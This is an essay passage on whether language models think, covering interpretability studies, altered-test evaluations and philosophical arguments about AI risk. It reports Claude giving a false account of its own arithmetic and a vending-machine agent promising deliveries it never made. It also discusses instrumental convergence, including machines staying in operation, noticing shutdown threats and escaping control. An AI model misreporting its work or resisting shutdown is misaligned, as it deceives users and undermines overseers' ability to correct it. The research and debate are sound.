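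Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by trigonometry. It treats each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock every hour is 30 degrees, so 3 is 90 degrees and 10 is 300 degrees. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0 and 1 for the number 3, and 0.5 and −0.87 for the number 10. It combines them using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = (cos a × cos b) − (sin a × sin b) = (0 × 0.5) − (1 × −0.87) = 0.87

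sin(a + b) = (sin a × cos b) + (cos a × sin b) = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × −0.87) = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The network never has to subtract 12, because angles a full turn apart have the same cosine and sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the angle of the result. If the right answer is 1 o'clock, it scores 1, and its neighbours, 12 and 2 o'clock, each score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours would score more than 0.99, too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore does the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. If we give our 12-hour clock another hand that turns five times as fast, the neighbours score −0.87 on it, and their total falls to 0. The right answer totals 2, and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

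To test this account, the researchers removed the parts of the network that did the trigonometry, and in other runs removed everything else. They repeated this at different stages of training and found that the trigonometric method had grown gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when the memorised answers faded, which happened because training penalised large weights and those answers were no longer needed.

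*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar trigonometric method in an image-generating model. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks can learn quite different mechanisms for this task under different training settings. Block's claim that different procedures can produce the same behaviour is therefore true of real networks, even very small ones.

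### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games they had kept out of its training, which made up a quarter of all possible games.

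Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the current board in the network's activations. Simple probes did badly. More complicated ones, which were small neural networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but they may have been computing much of the board themselves rather than reading it from the activations. In a later study, Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether it was black or white. Simple probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly.

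Both teams also edited the activations to alter the network's record of the board, for example by changing a disc's colour. The network then made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it uses this record to choose moves.

Nanda's team found that the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left. Other researchers found that the network also uses many local rules, including one that updates certain squares only when a disc lands on A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. A network can therefore represent the board accurately while maintaining that representation partly through such rules.

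### Steps inside a commercial model

Networks that only add or play Othello are tiny compared with commercial language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested their findings by altering the original model.

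One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude could have answered "Austin" from memory, without thinking of Texas. The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Causal abstraction requires this kind of swap, and the result is good evidence that Claude first identified Texas and then its capital. Claude also used a shortcut to "Austin" in parallel.

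The researchers also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a different line. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined. Still, a model that produces one word at a time can evidently choose a later word first and write towards it.

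To add 36 and 59, Claude used two methods at once. One set of features estimated that the total was near 92. Another used a memorised table of single-digit sums to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Claude's explanation of how it adds was false, because it described the method taught in schools rather than the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do them. The false explanation shows that a model's own account is poor evidence of how it works. It doesn't show that Claude wasn't thinking, since people are also unaware of most of what their brains do, as McDermott pointed out.

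Claude also used the feature for adding 6 and 9 to predict the publication date of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, by adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. So although Claude stores part of the addition table, it can apply it to problems that don't look like sums.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four freely available models do arithmetic and found a much less tidy mechanism than the clock. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. By repeating this for every component, they identified a set that accounted for 96% of one model's performance on the problems it got right. In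 the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

The researchers could match 91% of these important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made all those answers slightly more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single rule could produce the answer, but many rules together usually favoured the right number over all others. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer.

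Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Arguments about storage could not rule out this possibility, and it explains the models' occasional mistakes on ordinary sums. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves. The models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it harder to work digit by digit, and they had to answer without writing out any working. People who had to answer 226 − 68 immediately might also combine a rough estimate with the last digit.

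### Good routes and a doubtful map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The networks were not given the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, another on nearly shortest routes, and a third on random routes.

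The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of journeys it had not seen. The researchers then gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. A driver who knew the city would find another way round, but the network completed only 66% of its journeys without an illegal move, and only 6% when the chance was raised to 10%.

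Vafa and colleagues also compared different routes to the same intersection. A network that tracks its location should allow the same onward journeys from an intersection however it got there. On this test, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When they drew the map implied by the third network's directions, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers.

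An earlier study concluded that networks trained on taxi routes were very far from having recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random wandering, which has 1.5 billion weights, and found a remarkably accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. They then altered the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn suited the new position in more than half of the trials. They also found that the network represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, it still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

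The network made illegal turns because it kept losing track of the taxi's position, even though its internal map was good. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. On long, unfamiliar journeys, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection may become stronger. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

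So behaviour alone had led to the wrong diagnosis for this network, but the original diagnosis looks right for the other two. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position for only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. A probe may fail to find a map that is there, as the first attempts with Othello showed. But although one of these two networks gave the best directions on ordinary journeys, both failed almost completely when they met frequent detours, as we would expect if they had no good map.

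### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had discovered that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force between two bodies that grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions would also discover Newton's law of gravity.

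Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sets of orbits. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one formula, the force depended on the planet's mass but not on its distance from the sun. When they ran the same search on a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, they found the correct law every time.

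This test measures what the network learns next, so it gives only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. Failing to find Newton's law can't show that a system doesn't think, since Kepler never found it either. The five different formulas are stronger evidence against thinking, because even a physicist who didn't know the law would expect a single law to hold everywhere.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it was unlikely to discover a law about distance. It also had access to a long stretch of each orbit. When Liu and colleagues gave a network continuous positions and added some noise in training, it learned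 to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The original result therefore applies to one network and how it was trained, and doesn't prove that networks of this type can't discover physical laws.

### How much the findings can settle

These studies show that, in the cases researchers have traced, language models do more than look up stored text or count which words follow which. Claude's path from Dallas to Austin and the Othello network's board are nothing like the stored replies of Block's machine. But researchers have traced very little. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. Their findings don't explain how a much later Claude model came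 up with its crucial suggestion for the Riemann proof. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can explain may widen as models grow.

Several accounts may also fit the same network. Researchers have described how language models add as circles turning at different speeds, as a collection of partial rules, and as an estimate combined with a last digit. These descriptions overlap, since a circle that turns once every ten numbers tracks the last digit. Whether we call the result a procedure or a collection of partial rules depends partly on how much detail we include. The tools add to the uncertainty. One known problem that Barez and colleagues list is that a tool may find different features when researchers rerun it from a different random start.

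Even a complete account of a network would leave open whether its procedures amounted to intelligence. Block hoped for "richness" of processing but couldn't say what it was. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), suggest studying both the algorithms a trained network carries out and how it learned them. The change from memorising sums to computing them with trigonometry is one of their main examples.

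Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it. A system has conceptual understanding if it links many different signs of one thing to a single internal representation, as Claude does with the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it connects such representations into facts and keeps them up to date, as the Othello network does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them all, as the clock network does. At every level, they also want evidence that the system uses the representation, which requires altering the representation and observing the effect.

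They find all three levels in language models, operating alongside memorised phrases and crude shortcuts. They call this a "motley mix" and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. Even when a model has a good procedure, other mechanisms may override it. In one study, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed an argument's logical form, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd.

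People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. Most adults know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and they constantly use rules of thumb. If relying on partial rules ruled out intelligence, no person would be intelligent. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but say that people can notice when a shortcut is failing, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. In 2025 they cited weak results on Chollet's coloured grids as evidence that models are worse at finding new principles on the spot. Models have since improved so much that this evidence is out of date.

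Their three levels partly supply what Block lacked, because they explain what is missing from a machine that stores each reply separately. But reaching the highest level can't be enough for thought. The clock network reaches it, and hardly anyone would say that the network thinks, any more than a pocket calculator does. The network has only one principle and nothing else to connect it with. Thinking may require many such procedures that a system can combine and apply to unfamiliar subjects, as Claude did on a small scale when it used a rule for adding digits to date a journal. If so, people who judge by mechanism have their own reason to care about breadth, because a certain kind of breadth is part of the mechanism they are looking for.

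## Whether altered tests can reveal the mechanism

Few outsiders can examine the activations of a commercial model, but anyone who can use the model can change the questions. A system can get right answers on a test through a shortcut, meaning a rule that doesn't use the idea the test is meant to measure. It may then score as well on the usual questions as a system that has grasped the idea. But a shortcut works only because of some feature of the questions. If a tester changes that feature and keeps the idea the same, the two systems should answer differently, and the tester learns something about how they work.

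### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans arithmetic. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, so his owner was not secretly signalling to him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions without knowing the answers, and in other tests he used blinkers to stop Hans from seeing the questioner. Hans usually failed in both cases, although the sums were no harder. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw this.

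*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a similar case involving BERT, an early language model. Each question in one test gave an argument, such as that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and asked which of two statements fitted it, such as "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

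### School sums with an irrelevant fact

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the method to arithmetic. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in fifty ways. Someone who can work out the cost of a phone call at one price should be able to do so at another price.

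Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o scored 95% on both. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the statistical analysis should have treated the original and new problems as two separate samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their approach but conceded that, on the critics' assumptions, the differences were not statistically significant.

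The effect was much larger when the researchers added a fact that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63%, and the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 81% to 18%. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra fact.

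School problems seldom mention a number that doesn't matter, so using every number is a good shortcut. The models had probably learned this shortcut, but many pupils learn it too. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that new names would not confuse a pupil with real understanding, but they didn't test any pupils. Some of their extra facts are less clearly irrelevant than the size of the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader might reasonably assume that the donation was meant to affect the answer.

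These results are for models from 2024, and some of the failures had already nearly disappeared in the best of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 94% on problems with two extra steps, while the small Phi-3.5-mini fell to 45%. Irrelevant facts lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, about half of GPT-4o's drop.

### Puzzles that get longer

Some of the same researchers then made puzzles longer while keeping the rules fixed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The same simple method works for any number of disks.

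Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but began to fail at eight disks. The other reasoning models' accuracy also fell to near zero on each puzzle once it was long enough. As they approached that point, the models produced less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt gave them the method and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

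Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, found a serious mistake in the study. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions in a boat that holds three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the study marked the models wrong for not doing it. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. In someone else's repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

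Lawsen's reply doesn't explain all the failures. Lawsen calculates that the models had room to write out the moves for at least 12 disks, but admits that most of them collapsed before nine. Claude also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this may be because examples of the river puzzle are rarer on the web. A model might also pass Lawsen's test by remembering a program, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi.

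Small error rates also compound over long answers. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves (ten disks) almost never. Its score would collapse even though its method stayed the same. A constant error rate can't fully explain the results either, since it would put the first mistake at about the same point in every puzzle, and Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth with twelve. The study shows that these models were unreliable over long sequences, but not that they had no grasp of the method.

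### Defining a concept and using it

A tester can ask for a different use of the same idea instead of making a question harder. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters more for machines than for people. An exam can cover only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, it might pass the exam and still not know what a haiku is.

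The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and equally often at editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

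Mancoridis and colleagues assume too much about people. They write that "we have faith" that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus, but pupils can learn a definition by heart and be unable to use it. The results show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can apply a concept. But to show that models differ from people here, the researchers would need to give people the same tasks.

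### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did have human results for comparison in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 simple puzzles in the style of Chollet's coloured grids, each built around an idea such as "inside" or "above". They asked three models for both the answer and the rule behind it, then judged whether each rule was the one the designers had intended.

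On answers alone, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% and people scored 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or unintended, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 received each grid as digits, which were meant to be arbitrary labels for the colours. It proposed finding the least common colours, sorting them by digit and taking the second, which happened to give the right answer.

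The comparison is not quite fair, because the people saw coloured pictures and might also have noticed patterns in the digits if given them. About 19% of the people's rules also could not be classified. The models may not have used the rules they stated, since Claude has given a false account of how it adds. Beger and colleagues found that the answer fitted the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the stated rules useful evidence, but a model could still have found the answer in one way and described another.

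The stated rules did suggest a new test. If models were relying on the order of the digits, replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" should lower their scores. In two preliminary runs, GPT-5.2's score on the first version of ARC fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. The model may have learned patterns in the digits, or it may find grids of punctuation harder to read. Either way, it solved most of the puzzles it could solve before, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits.

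### Newer models

In 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined the last two experiments. For each of 400 published ARC puzzles, they asked models to do five things besides solving it:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before"

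GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. These three and two Chinese models passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the range was 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models were also inconsistent when given the same tasks again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. To measure how much this inconsistency mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Five different tasks exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, and five attempts at the same task did so 20.2% of the time. So most, but not all, of the apparent failure to use a rule in a new way was ordinary unreliability.

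When a model had written a correct program but then got a related task wrong, its answer usually contradicted the program. But each task began in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't consult its program and had to work out the rule again, whereas a person who had found the rule would remember it. The researchers also set most models to a low level of reasoning and didn't give the five extra tasks to a comparison group of people.

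*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency in another way, by giving models with public weights 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids for each rule. The best model solved 63% of the grids on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with that average would get all ten right on 63% of puzzles if it either had the rule or didn't, and on about 1% if it had an independent 63% chance on each grid. The actual result lies between these, which suggests that the models often have a rule that works for only some grids, or apply a good rule unreliably.

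Some failures on altered tests have largely disappeared. The later levels of ARC Prize's games are altered tests of what a player learned on the earlier ones. In spring 2026 these levels exposed Claude Opus 4.7's false theories, but by September GPT-6 Astra was completing almost every level with the adapted harness. All the models in *PotARCin* are older than Astra, so newer models may also be less inconsistent than the ones it tested.

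### Competence and performance

Failing a test can be as misleading as passing one. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who doesn't know the subject but passes by cheating, and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety.

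Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines and make comparisons "species-fair" by giving both sides similar constraints. On the coloured grids, o3's score fell from 76% to 29% when it received pictures instead of digits, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the picture puzzles. It often misjudged the size of a grid or drew the answer wrongly after finding the right idea. Its score overstated its capacity for abstraction when it received digits and understated it when it received pictures.

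*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example, from a test of whether a model recognises that someone holds a false belief. A model trained only to predict text may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, which a tester can check directly.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models usually apply the distinction in only one direction, looking for reasons to discount a success but seldom for reasons to excuse a failure. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner describes a related bias, the tendency to compare machines with an idealised person who never makes mistakes. The experiments on school sums and definitions are open to this criticism, because both compare models with what a person who understood would do.

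Another form of bias is to dismiss an ability because the machine doesn't exercise it in the human way. Beger and colleagues avoid this. When a rule fits the examples but isn't the one the designers had in mind, they call it "unintended" and don't count it as incorrect. Whether such a rule deserves less credit should depend on how widely it works. The small network that adds by trigonometry does nothing like what children learn, but its method works for every sum in its clock arithmetic. Claude's rule about colour codes would fail if someone renumbered the colours. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to speak of "shortcuts" if a huge system of correlations gave a machine abilities equal to human understanding. It would not for anyone who judges by ability, though someone who judges by mechanism would still want to know what the correlations were.

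### What altered tests can't distinguish

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has grasped an idea or is using a particular shortcut. Suppose also that the model would pass an altered test 95% of the time if it had grasped the idea and 20% of the time if it were using the shortcut. If the model passes, the probability that it has grasped the idea rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. But to design this test, the tester had to guess what the shortcut was. A model using another shortcut that nobody had thought of might also pass 95% of the time, and a pass would then be no evidence against that shortcut.

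Sending von Osten away was a sensible test of Clever Hans, and Hans passed it, but it only ruled out signals from von Osten. Pfungst had to suspect that every questioner was giving signals before he could test for them. More tests help, but for any finite set of questions, a rule could answer them all correctly and still fail on others.

Testers can get help in guessing what to alter. Beger and colleagues tried changing the digits because of the rules that models gave, and the program that beat KataGo found the ring of stones without anyone suggesting it. An automatic search can find weaknesses that people would not think of, but only among the cases it tries. Once a weakness is public, developers can train a model on similar cases, which may remove the shortcut or only teach the model to handle the cases in the new test.

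An altered test can give more reliable evidence about the conditions in which a system will fail than about the mechanism responsible. One of the taxi-route networks had a good map but kept losing track of its position, so it made illegal turns that suggested it had no proper map.

Block's machine would pass any altered test that fit within its hour, because its team would have stored replies to the kiwi problem both with and without the detail about the five small kiwis. We can rule the machine out only because it would be impossibly large.

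## Whether danger depends on breadth or on being really intelligent

If a program empties a customer's bank account, the customer loses the same amount whether the program reasoned its way in or followed a stored list of steps. Someone judging how dangerous a system is may therefore not need to know whether it thinks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, take this approach.

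### Harm without a mind

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He chose this meaning because it is the most useful for working out what a system would do. He points out that a machine might fall short of some richer ideal of reason and still be very powerful.

He then defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner could in principle care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Russell makes a similar point while leaving open whether the machine wants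 anything. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes him as saying that anything with a definite objective "will automatically act as if it also has instrumental goals".

Russell has told critics that he worries chiefly about how good machines may become at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness", according to *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He calls a decision good if it is likely to achieve the objective that people gave the system, but that objective may leave out something they care about. For example, suppose a program runs a factory and has £100 an hour to divide between raw materials and filters for the chimney. Each pound spent on materials produces one unit of goods, and the program's objective counts only goods. The best plan spends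 all £100 on materials. A clumsy planner might have left some money for the filters by accident, a mistake that a better planner would avoid.

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, rejected this kind of worry. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine could set out to destroy us only if it had real malicious motives, and that real motives require consciousness. He concluded that computers rising up by themselves were "not a real danger".

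The mathematician Olle Häggström answers Searle in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* without disputing the Chinese room argument. He points out that Searle accepts that a computer could duplicate all of a person's outward behaviour. Such a computer must contain something that functions like desires, which Häggström calls "z-desires" (z for zombie). A chess program that has tuned itself by playing thousands of games may develop a z-desire to put both its rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to. Whether that desire is real makes no difference to its opponent, and a z-desire to get rid of humanity would likewise be just as dangerous as a real one.

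Häggström is right that the label "intelligent" makes no difference to the harm, and Bostrom's argument never required malice. But how a system works may still affect what it does. Claudius, the copy of Claude in charge of vending machines, promised to deliver goods in person but never did. A system that keeps to a goal and finds ways around obstacles is much more dangerous than one that only writes a few lines as if it were doing so.

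### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard argument for the gravest kind of risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI might destroy humanity.

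They consider both premises true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means what they call general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal one has, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, just as "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that rivers hold money.

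Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing and stop, so a machine that far exceeded people in all kinds of thinking should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays far better than any person but is no threat to anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to step back from the game and notice, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a person who steps back from a game may also see a reason not to win. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy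 it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think of bribing its opponent but could not realise that some things matter more than winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the line isn't arbitrary. The machine can judge whether a bribe would help it win because its goal supplies the test, but to judge whether winning is worthwhile it would need some other test, which by assumption it lacks. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the ecosystem goal, and promises to preserve 10^17 paperclips if it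 does. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

He adds that greater intelligence doesn't mean accepting more ideas, since an intelligent agent also rejects false ones. A machine that cares only about Go can consider the thought that killing people is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" to the machine, it may conclude that the thought is false.

Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Bostrom answers that even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them.

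Häggström has the stronger argument, because Müller and Cannon treat two abilities as one. To escape human control, a machine would need to understand a great deal about computers, people and institutions, but it would not need to judge its own final goal by a moral standard. A successful con artist understands other people's sense of honour well enough to exploit it, but that understanding doesn't make him honest. The first premise therefore requires breadth, but not everything Müller and Cannon include in general intelligence.

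However, the second premise, that a brilliant machine *could* have a terrible goal, doesn't establish how likely it is to have one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend this premise only as a possibility and then rely on a stronger claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because intelligence and values evolved together and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That is a good point about animals, but engineers can train a machine to pursue almost any objective they can score. No definition of intelligence can settle how often training produces harmful goals, because that is a question about what real systems tend to do.

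Müller and Cannon also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that the standard argument shows such AI would end humanity.

### What breadth adds

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. Nobody can recall a model once people have copies, so Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's use for crime. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that this covered both the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, and that Moonshot aimed to preserve general programming skill.

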